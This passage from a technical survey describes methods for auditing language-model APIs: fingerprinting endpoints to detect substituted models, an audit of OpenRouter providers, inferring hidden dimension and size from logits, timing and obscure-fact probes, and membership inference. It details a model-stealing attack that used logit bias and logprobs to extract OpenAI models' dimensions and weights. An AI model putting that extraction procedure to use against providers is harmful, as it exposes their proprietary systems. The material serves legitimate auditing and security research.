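Asking forty questions once each gave 92.5% accuracy, and asking twenty questions twice each gave 90.7%. Repeating questions is useful here, unlike repeating questions about a model's maker, because the answers vary and their frequencies are part of the fingerprint.

Accuracy also depends on the scoring formula. On 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, Parikh's score identified the right model from forty answers 92% of the time. Counting matches with each model's most common answers gave 76%, and a standard distance between answer distributions gave 65%. One answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution, and counting matches with the most common answers ignores the rarer ones that often distinguish two models.

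These figures come from models on the list, which answered without a system prompt and in the same rounds of collection as the profiles. The blinded test on DeepInfra was harder. Parikh guessed correctly ten times out of ten (95% interval 69% to 100%) using nearly all the questions, and eight times out of ten (44% to 97%) using only the best twenty. In one of the two errors, the true model came second in a near tie.

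A system prompt reduces accuracy further. In Parikh's test of 14 models, "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the number of answers, and the prompt naming the model Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered some of the loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 94% under the generic prompt and 91% under the Ava prompt.

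### The audit of 96 endpoints

Parikh then applied the method to the providers on OpenRouter. He pinned 104 endpoints in turn and asked each one all 96 questions four times. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. He could not score eight endpoints because they returned no data or their model had no profile. The other 96 endpoints advertised 13 open models between them, and 92 gave answers closest to those of the model they advertised.

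The table lists the other four. The margin, which uses natural logarithms, is the advertised model's score minus the score of the best other model, averaged over the questions, so it is negative for a mismatch.

| Advertised model | Closest profile | Rank of the advertised model among 94 | Margin per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | −7.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | −2.4 |
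| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | −0.25 |

The median margin of the 92 matches was +1.6, and the lowest was +0.12. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed by about as small a margin as the weakest matches passed by, while Llama 4 Maverick was far from matching. These margins don't translate directly into odds, because the score treats answers as independent even though Parikh found that many questions carry similar information.

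Each of the 92 matches means that the advertised model is the best candidate on the list. This is good evidence that the provider did not substitute one of the other 93 models, but poor evidence that it ran the model at full precision, because many endpoints matched despite declaring 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

### Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick

In a follow-up to the audit, Parikh asked the suspect Maverick endpoint and two other Maverick providers for the date, any instructions given before the message, and the model's name and maker, sampling each question three times. Two of the suspect endpoint's three replies about its name gave Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. All three of its replies about instructions included the claim that Google had trained it. The replies from the other two providers gave Llama and Meta every time.

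The self-report alone could have come from mislabelled training data or a hidden instruction. The bills are harder to explain that way.

| Message | Input tokens billed for Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere | Input tokens billed by the suspect endpoint | Input tokens billed for Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Earlier instructions | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Name and maker | 21 | 24 | 24 |

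The surplus varies (5, 3 and 3 tokens), which suggests a different tokenizer or chat template rather than a fixed hidden prompt. The counts match Gemma 4's exactly.

Each innocent explanation accounts for only part of the evidence. An instruction to claim to be Gemma would explain the name but not the token counts. Fine-tuning Llama on Gemma's output might explain the name and the one-word answers, but the fine-tuned model would normally keep Llama's tokenizer. A billing error might explain the token counts, but not why the endpoint named the same favourite smells and poets as Gemma. Parikh concluded that the endpoint served Gemma 4 under Maverick's name, which is by far the best explanation. The case for the 31B version depends more on the fingerprint, because another size of Gemma 4 could share the tokenizer and the name.

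Parikh sent his finding to the provider and OpenRouter on October 14, 2026, when the endpoint was still billing by Gemma's token counts. The provider denied the finding, saying it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

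On the four-grade scale, the substitution is corroborated but not confirmed. The denial came without records and does not explain the strongest evidence. OpenRouter's check confirms the token counts but not which weights produced the replies. The delisting cannot be taken as an admission, since Parikh does not report who removed the endpoint or why. Deployment records could settle the matter, and they might also show something the probes cannot, which is whether the provider substituted the model deliberately or pointed a name at the wrong server by mistake.

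### Three mismatches without a proven substitute

The suspect Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning first, in a median of three output tokens. Its answers still resembled Kimi K2's after Parikh replaced its default system prompt with his own, so the default prompt was not the cause. In the control described earlier, other Kimi K2.5 endpoints also matched Kimi K2 once reasoning was off, so the fingerprint cannot separate the two models here. Parikh considered a reasoning setting the more likely explanation, which is sensible because providers often differ in this setting and the explanation doesn't require a second model. To separate the two models, a tester would need other questions that known copies of each answer differently when reasoning is off.

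The **Mistral Small 3.2** endpoint belonged to Mistral itself. Its answers were closest to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two of three rounds and to those of the older Mixtral 8x22B in the other. Its responses identified Mistral AI as the maker, but any Mistral model's should. The token counts didn't help either, because Mistral's own service bills Small 3.2 and Small 2603 identically (21, 45 and 26 tokens for the three messages).

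Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or it may have been running the advertised weights with a hidden 12-token prompt that changed the answers. Parikh's other results count somewhat against a hidden prompt. When he added "You are a helpful assistant." to requests to other providers' endpoints for the four mismatched models, 21 of the 22 endpoints that returned answers still matched the advertised model. A different prompt might have a larger effect, so a tester could try a range of 12-token prompts on a trusted copy of Mistral Small 3.2 and see whether any makes it resemble the newer release.

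**DeepSeek V4 Flash.** The closest profile was Qwen 3.8 27B in the audit but Grok 4.5 in both later rounds, so neither should be taken as the model behind the endpoint. The billed token counts matched DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a constant 79 tokens. Two other providers had the same surplus and still matched DeepSeek V4 Flash, which makes added text a weaker explanation for the mismatch, though texts of the same length could still differ.

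The endpoint's reasoning was more suspicious. It used 2,100 to 3,800 tokens to reason about the date and its instructions, while another provider with the same surplus used 42 to 485. The reasoning also included a line saying that Google had trained the model and a question about whether it could call itself Gemma, although its final replies named DeepSeek. Models can invent instructions in their reasoning just as they can in their replies, so the text about Google is weak evidence. Parikh thought the evidence as a whole suggested that the endpoint was not serving the advertised weights, but he could not establish what it was serving instead.

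### The nearest name on a closed list

The changing names given to the DeepSeek endpoint illustrate a weakness of closed lists. Some profile always ranks first, even if the true model isn't on the list.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) identifies the model inside a chatbot or other application, or returns "none of these". It accepts the best match only if that match's score exceeds the second-best by a set margin. To choose the margin, Li, Zhang and Meng remove the true model from the list and count how often the method still names a model. A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches.

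If Parikh had required a margin of 0.47 per question in his audit, an estimated 5% of his 92 matches would have become "none of these". He did not test how many unknown models this rule would have caught, so we can't yet judge it on his data.

The margin also fails in predictable cases. Two close relatives on the list may have nearly equal scores, which would lead to a rejection even if one of them is correct. If the API runs an unlisted fine-tune of a listed model, the parent may have a clear lead over every other candidate and be accepted. When *AdaptPrint* tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B under six sampling settings each, the original Llama came first in 8 of 12 cases. Those matches correctly identify the model's origin but not the exact model running.

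### When another method fits better

Parikh's method suits an endpoint that accepts arbitrary questions and adds little text of its own. Other methods work better under other conditions or when "the same model" is defined differently.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method for identifying a model from its replies to requests for coin flips, random digits and similar sequences. A trained classifier uses 179 features of the replies. Parikh cites accuracies of 96.5% on 17 endpoints with eight queries and 90% on 45 models with 16. The small number of queries makes IRIS attractive when each call is expensive, but Parikh did not run it on his own 94 models. Because a longer list makes identification harder, the cited figures do not show that IRIS needs fewer queries for the same task.

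FLIPS (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for random sequences of two symbols and treats the same weights with a different system prompt or quantization as a different instance. According to Parikh's summary, it identified 96% of 237 instances from a closed list and 90% when "none of these" was a possible answer. A customer who wants to know whether a service has changed in any way may prefer this definition. It would be a poor basis for accusing a provider of substituting another model, because adding a system prompt would also count as a change.

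*AdaptPrint* is designed for applications that have long system prompts and refuse questions outside their subject. A medical assistant might not agree to name a reptile. The method therefore writes questions on the application's own subject and compares the reply with those of the candidate models in three ways:

- It asks each candidate the same question.
- It gives each candidate the first part of the application's reply and compares the continuation with the rest of that reply.
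- It asks the application and the candidates a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context.

The last two comparisons use a long shared text because it should outweigh the hidden system prompt. *AdaptPrint* tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts and, using three initial questions, ranked the right model first among 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time with references collected under a general system prompt, and 57.4% with references from a variety of prompts and only 12 candidates. The MMD test was right 7.5% of the time with the general prompt, because it gave many candidates the same score. *AdaptPrint* was evaluating its own method under conditions that method was designed for, but the results are still a good reason not to expect LLMmap's 95% inside a real application.

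One safety filter also flagged three of LLMmap's eight fixed queries as attempts to inject instructions. A filter for irrelevant questions blocked 133 of 144 combinations of query and application for LLMmap, compared with 3 of 54 for *AdaptPrint*. *AdaptPrint* cost an estimated $0.044 per target. It works less well when replies differ greatly in length. For example, it had trouble identifying MiMo-V2.5 because the extra text in that model's long replies reduced the measured overlap. It also assumes that one model answers throughout the session.

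New questions also help against a dishonest provider. Parikh published his 96 questions, so a provider could send them to the genuine model, put the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or train a cheaper model to imitate them. He suggests keeping a changing set of secret questions but has not tested this. His results give some reason to think it would work, since the random sets of 40 questions he drew each identified the right model 89% to 94% of the time. A tester would have to collect new reference answers for the secret questions, and publishing those questions would let the provider prepare for them too.

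## Estimating size and architecture

If a fingerprint matches an endpoint to a known model, the tester can look up that model's published size. Most developers of closed models publish neither the size nor the architecture, so the tester has to infer them from the replies.

An estimate of a model's size or architecture can rest on a mathematical constraint or on a correlation. For example, the last step of a language model limits the outputs the model can produce, and the limit depends on the model's width. This constraint holds for every model with the standard last step, so the main risk is measuring the limit badly. Larger models also tend to know more obscure facts, but this correlation holds only on average among the models measured so far, so it can mislead about a new model even if every measurement is accurate.

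### How logits reveal the hidden dimension

A standard model gets its logits by multiplying the hidden state $h$, a list whose length is the hidden dimension $d$, by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Suppose an invented model has only four tokens, a hidden dimension of 2, and this matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

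The table shows what it calculates for three prompts.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

A tester can see no more than the logits, but these follow a pattern. For every prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. The logits for prompt C are also exactly twice those for A minus those for B. However many prompts the tester adds, the logits for two prompts will be enough to construct those for all the others.

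A real model has the same limit, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of $W$, so $d$ independent lists are enough to construct all the others.

To find $d$, the tester puts the lists side by side in a matrix and calculates its singular values. Each singular value measures how much the lists vary in one direction, and the number of nonzero values is the number of independent directions. The matrix for the three lists above has singular values of 8.03, 6.29 and 0, so the tester can infer that $d$ is 2.

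In a real model, rounding makes the remaining values tiny rather than zero. If the last logit for prompt C were −5.01 instead of −5, the third singular value would be about 0.002. The tester therefore looks for the largest drop from one value to the next. Here the first value is 1.3 times the second, while the second is more than 3,000 times the third, so the answer is still 2.

APIs return logprobs rather than logits, but this is easy to correct because a logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in the list. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) removes that number by subtracting each list's average. For prompt A, the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and the logprobs (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44) both become (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5).

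The method needs more than $d$ prompts because the number of lists of logits limits how many directions they can vary in. Two lists, for example, vary in at most two directions, whatever the model's width. The method also needs logits for more than $d$ tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on six open models with hidden dimensions from 768 to 8,192. Five of the estimates were exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. The researchers investigated and found that this model's outputs use only 757 dimensions. The method therefore measures how many dimensions the outputs use, which can be slightly fewer than the model's hidden dimension.

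A provider can also deliberately inflate the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 by adding columns to $W$ and filling the matching part of the hidden state with random noise. The constraint applies to the calculation that produced the outputs, so a tester has to assume that the provider hasn't altered that calculation to disguise the model.

### What the 2024 attack recovered

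No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of logits. They rebuilt it from two features that OpenAI offered at the time. The API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, and customers could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens moved them into the top five, alongside the token $R$ that had been most likely already. The logprobs $y$ then give the original gap between each promoted token $i$ and $R$:

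$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If a bias of 20 gives the promoted token a logprob of −0.1 and $R$'s logprob is −3.1, then the promoted token's original logit was 17 below $R$'s. Each query reveals four such gaps. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 requires gaps for slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million queries.

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five of its models.

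| Model | Hidden dimension found | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It had never published the first three, but it had retired those models and allowed their release. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has checked a probe's result for a closed model against its own records.

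The researchers also recovered the whole matrix $W$ for ada and babbage, except for a transformation that they couldn't determine from the outputs. This cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers to combine the bias setting with logprobs makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it. A tester can still raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias needed reveals the gap between the logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack with logprobs.

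Published accounts partly differ on what access remains. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a logprob only for the token the model chose, and no longer accept a bias. Finlayson and colleagues describe an OpenAI API whose bias setting can still reveal any token's logprob. The difference greatly affects cost, so a tester should check what the endpoint returns before choosing a method.

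Complete logprobs would also help to identify a model. Almost all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last step, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches and rotates the sphere, so every list of logits lies on a $d$-dimensional ellipse specific to the model. Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from five open models, two of which were neighbouring versions of Olmo 2. Each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

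Someone who holds the weights can make this comparison with a single list of logprobs, but an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse. The computation needed for the known method grows as the sixth power of the hidden dimension. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden dimension of 64. Doing the same for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much computation. An outsider with enough access can find the hidden dimension, but currently can't recover the ellipse of a large model.

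### Working from single logprobs and response times

Ellis and colleagues published a method called NightVision in July 2026 for APIs that return only the chosen token's logprob. It estimates the hidden dimension in four steps:

1. Write thousands of prompts from unusual sequences of characters, such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew letters, so that the model's next token is hard to predict.
2. Send each prompt many times at temperature 2, and record every token that appears along with its logprob.
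3. Discard tokens and prompts with gaps in the record until the rest form a complete table.
4. Analyse the table much as Carlini and colleagues did, and round the result to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such numbers.

The cost comes from the second step. The table must contain more than $d$ tokens that appeared for every remaining prompt, and unlikely tokens appear only after many attempts. Sending 20,000 prompts a million times each takes 20 billion requests. Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens in practice. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $20,000. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed for the same models.

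On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few for each token. For some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the error was between 49% and 64%.

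These errors can occur even when the constraint holds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was well below the true 4,096 because even the largest budget produced too little data to show where the values level off. A table that is too small can give only a lower bound. If doubling the budget produces a larger number, the true dimension may be larger still.

The hidden dimension alone does not give a model's size, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers. Layers are the successive stages of the calculation, and their number, $L$, is the model's depth. For a dense model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the formula that NightVision uses for the parameter count is approximately

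$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

A hidden dimension of 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,000 and 32 layers give 8 billion parameters. With 64 layers, the total is 15 billion.

NightVision estimates the depth from response times. The tester sends very long prompts and asks for very short replies, so that the model spends most of the time processing the prompt. This involves comparing each token with the others in every layer, which makes the time grow roughly with the square of the prompt's length, $\ell$:

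$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

The tester finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing open models of known depth, then times the target and solves for $L$. The timing needs only 10 million tokens.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, assuming the tester already had an accurate hidden dimension. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own estimates of the hidden dimension instead, the average errors on a set of larger models were about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For models below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%. The parameter estimates also used the exact vocabulary size and, where available, the model's real proportions, which a tester of a closed model would lack.

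Unlike the estimate of the hidden dimension, the timing estimate depends on a correlation. It assumes that the target runs about as efficiently as the reference models. If the provider's chips and software are twice as fast, $\beta$ is half as large, and a tester who doesn't know this will infer half the true number of layers. Even in a controlled test, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different $\beta$ from the others. Ellis and colleagues propose an adjustment for different hardware, but they have not tested the timing method in varied serving environments, where other customers' requests also affect the delay. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model with trillions.

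### Obscure facts as a measure of size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from text alone. Li, of Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway. A harder one asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and some of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one thing associated with their work. Reasoning doesn't help much with these questions, because the model must have stored the answer.

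The amount of information a model stores sets a minimum on its size, but this minimum alone is far too low to give a useful estimate. Li cites estimates that a model can store between 2 and about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, and he puts the exact founding year of an institution at about 9 bits. If all 1,400 answers took 9 bits each, they would come to 12,600 bits, which a model with about 6,000 parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. To reach the published estimates of billions or trillions of parameters, Li has to assume that a model's score on this small sample correlates with how much it knows overall, and that this in turn correlates with its size.

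He measured the correlation on a calibration set of open models, fitting a straight line between accuracy $A$ and the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$. The line can then be inverted to estimate the size of a closed model:

$$A = a + b\log_{10} N \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \hat{N} = 10^{(A-a)/b}$$

In the July 2026 revision, the slope $b$ is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Inverting the line magnifies small differences in accuracy. An extra 5 points multiplies the estimated size by

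$$10^{0.05/0.159} \approx 2.1$$

and an extra 10 points multiplies it by 4.3. Anything that shifts a score by 5 points without changing the model's size therefore makes the estimate about twice as large or half as large.

Scores on obscure facts still track model size much better than scores on ordinary benchmarks do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, open models of the same size improved by about 2 points a month as training methods got better. A tester who estimated size from those scores would mistake that improvement for an increase in size. Across the 30 models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size accounted for 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in Li's obscure-fact scores.

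### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The April 2026 version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The figure spread quickly on social media.

Two outside researchers then reran the analysis with Li's published code and data. A model lost a point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that scores on a tier could be negative, but the researchers found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, a step known as flooring.

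Flooring helps small models most, because they often guess when they don't know. Suppose a small model answers 10 of the 200 questions in a tier correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 40. Its score for that tier is (10 − 150)/200, or −70%, which flooring raises to zero. The overall score is the average of seven tiers, so flooring this tier adds 10 points.

Raising the small models' scores flattened the line. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points for each tenfold increase in size in Li's fit, compared with about 28 in the critics' corrected fit. A model that scores 10 points higher than another therefore appears 4.8 times as large in Li's fit and 2.3 times as large in the corrected one.

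The critics also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these were about researchers who shared a name with another researcher. A model that answered correctly about the other person would have lost a point. The count is probably too low, since the critics did not check every question by hand.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The critics presented this figure as evidence that the estimates depended too heavily on choices in the analysis, not as the model's true size.

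Li accepted the criticism and published results under other scoring rules. The table gives these results for all 89 open models in the original calibration set. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Score for a wrong answer | Flooring | $R^2$ | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion |
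| −0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion |
| −1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| −1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |

The fourth row uses the same rule as the original estimate, but shows 8.8 trillion rather than 9.7 trillion because it is for GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning. Li conceded that he should have reported a range and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li's July revision gives wrong answers a score of zero, which makes flooring irrelevant, and removes or repairs many of the flawed questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The same scoring rule gave 7.6 trillion with the original questions and models, so the changes to the questions and the calibration set must also have contributed to the reduction. Li credits the critics in the revision and reports how the estimates vary with the scoring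 rule.

The revised interval runs from about the critics' estimate to well above his first estimate, so it doesn't show which of the two was closer to the true size. OpenAI has not published the size, and no other record is available to check against.

### Refusals and extrapolation

The revised method still counts a refusal as ignorance, so a model that often declines to answer will seem smaller than one that has the same knowledge but declines less. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, a gap that would imply the older model is about 22 times as large. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%.

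Li thinks most of the gap comes from the newer model's refusals, which seems likely given how much the refusal rate changed. But a tester can't tell from the answers how much Sonnet 4 knows and declines to say, so they should treat its estimate as a lower bound and report the refusal rate beside it. Penalising wrong answers raises the estimates of cautious models, but the tester must then choose a penalty again, and that choice caused much of the trouble in April.

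Reasoning can also change the size estimate. In the April version, Grok 4.20 appeared to have 540 billion parameters when it reasoned before answering and 110 billion when it did not. The critics' corrections reduced this gap only slightly, to a factor of 3.9, but they reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from a factor of 2.2 to 1.2. Testers should therefore use the same reasoning setting as for the calibration models, or at least report both results.

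The largest closed models may also lie beyond the range of the calibration set. The biggest open model in the set, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li counts only two calibration points above 1 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5, 4.7 trillion, is about three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It depends on the line continuing unchanged beyond the sizes anyone has been able to check. Li warns that the uncertainty there is greater than the published intervals suggest.

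Li's way of sorting questions into tiers adds another distortion. He used six "landmark" models of increasing size, and assigned a question to a tier if that tier's landmark answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. Each landmark was therefore bound to do well on its own tier. The April method estimated 3.1 trillion parameters for Kimi K2.5, the fifth tier's landmark, which has about 1 trillion. It estimated 41 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sixth tier's landmark. Li left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his table of estimates for this reason.

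### Why a good fit did not protect the estimate

The April fit had an $R^2$ of 0.917, but the typical distance from the line was 4.2 points of accuracy, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in size. The largest model in the calibration set was about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and across such a wide range, a line can account for most of the variation and still be quite far off for individual models.

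Li also tested the fit by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. In the revised version, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. This is good evidence that the method gives rough sizes for open models, but it can't show that the method works on closed models, which may differ in training data, refusal rate, and size.

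Two versions of the analysis can agree on a model whose size is known and disagree about one whose size is not:

| Model | Known size | April estimate | Critics' corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not published | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

Both estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are close to the truth, so testing that model alone gives no reason to prefer either version. The choice has a large effect only on the estimates for the models whose sizes are unknown.

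Li chose the penalty and the flooring because they gave a high $R^2$, but several other rules fitted almost equally well and gave very different answers. Halving the penalty from 1 point to half a point and removing the flooring lowered $R^2$ only from 0.917 to 0.878, but cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 to 3.1 trillion parameters. The critics found that a penalty of a quarter of a point fitted better than any rule in the table, with an $R^2$ of 0.925, but gave sizes for closed models that they thought implausibly small. The fit to open models therefore can't identify the right rule for closed ones.

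Fixing the analysis in advance would have stopped Li from choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results, but he could still have fixed a poor one. Repeating the estimate under every defensible rule and reporting the whole range is more informative. For GPT-5.5, the rules in the table give 1.9 to 8.8 trillion. The published 90% interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it measures only how far models fall from the line produced by one scoring rule.

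### What survived the re-analysis

The relationship between model size and knowledge of obscure facts remained strong among open models. The critics' corrected fit had an $R^2$ of 0.815, and Li's revised fit had one of 0.910 across 93 models. The critics thought the basic idea was sound and deserved more careful work.

Li's finding that this relationship doesn't change over time also survived the critics' reanalysis. A proposed rule called the Densing Law holds that the capability developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.2 points a month. Across 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, Li found a change of −0.1 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +0.1. The critics repeated the analysis with several adjustments, including for developer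 and model family, and their estimates never came close to the predicted rise. A tester can therefore compare models from different years without correcting for their release dates, at least for open models from this period.

The evidence is weaker for Li's claim that knowledge in MoE models depends on their total parameters rather than the smaller number active for each token. In the April version, total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 51%. But most of the MoE models had similar numbers of active parameters, which makes any relationship with accuracy harder to detect. Predictions of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. That still favours total parameters, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

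Li's data may also help with ancestry, because unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question.

The corrected analysis did not support the exact sizes originally estimated for closed models, or some of the comparisons between them. The April estimate put GPT-5.5 at 2.4 times the size of GPT-5, which Li took as a sign that OpenAI had moved to a larger model. The corrected estimate was 1.1 times. Reporting a ratio instead of an absolute size therefore does not avoid the problem.

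The method is better suited to coarse claims about models within the calibrated range. Suppose a provider advertises an open model with a trillion parameters but serves one with 10 billion. On the revised line, the substitute should score about 32 points lower, much more than scores ordinarily vary between runs. Refusals can also create a gap of more than 20 points, so the tester would still have to check whether the endpoint answered wrongly or declined to answer. If a trusted copy of the advertised model is available, the tester can give it the same questions and compare the two scores without estimating a size.

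## Testing claims about training data and ancestry

Many disputes about language models concern their history, such as whether a developer trained a model on a certain book or built it from a competitor's model. The table lists four such claims, the main alternative to each, and the replies a tester should expect.

| Claim | Expected if it is true | Main rival | Expected under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
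| The training data included this text | The text gets a higher probability than the same model would have given it without training on it | The text is predictable, or resembles other training text | The probability is high, but no higher than for similar unseen text |
| The training data end on this date | Answers about events turn into guesses after the date | The data run later but contain little about the last few months | Answers get worse gradually, and some about later events are right |
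| Model B descends from model A | B shares A's arbitrary errors and carries traces of A's training order | The two developers used similar data | B often answers like A but carries no trace of A's training order |
| B's developer trained it on A's replies | B sometimes names A and shares A's arbitrary errors | B's training data included web pages about A | B sometimes names A but shares few of its errors |

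### Membership inference and the problem of dates

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether its training data included a given text. Texts in the training data are called members. Training raises the probability a model gives to its training texts, so the simplest method averages the logprobs of a text's tokens and treats a high average as a sign of membership.

Predictable texts get high averages too. A model may well give a routine weather report a higher average than an unusual poem, even if it was trained on the poem and not on the report. The tester therefore needs to know what average the same model would have given the text without training on it.

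Early studies seemed to show that membership inference worked well. They often measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) says that several of these studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. But the early researchers usually had no access to the training data. They took older texts as members and texts from after the model's cutoff as non-members, so the two groups differed in age as well as in membership.

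*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how much this matters by separating members from non-members without querying any model. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A classifier based on which words appeared identified 94.7% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published method, which had access to a model.

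The blind methods did better than the published ones on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. Choosing members and non-members from closer dates reduced the difference between them but did not remove it. One dataset used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and a conference deadline fell in the same month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from that conference's files.

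A tester can use a model that never saw the records in question as a control. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of tabular data, repeats each test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. If the test separates suspected training records from other records 80% of the time on the target model and 78% of the time on the blind model, only the extra two points can be evidence that the target trained on the suspected records.

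### What happens when chance decides the members

The blind baselines show that the early evaluations were unsound, but not whether the methods detect membership. To find that out, researchers have to choose at random which texts a model trains on.

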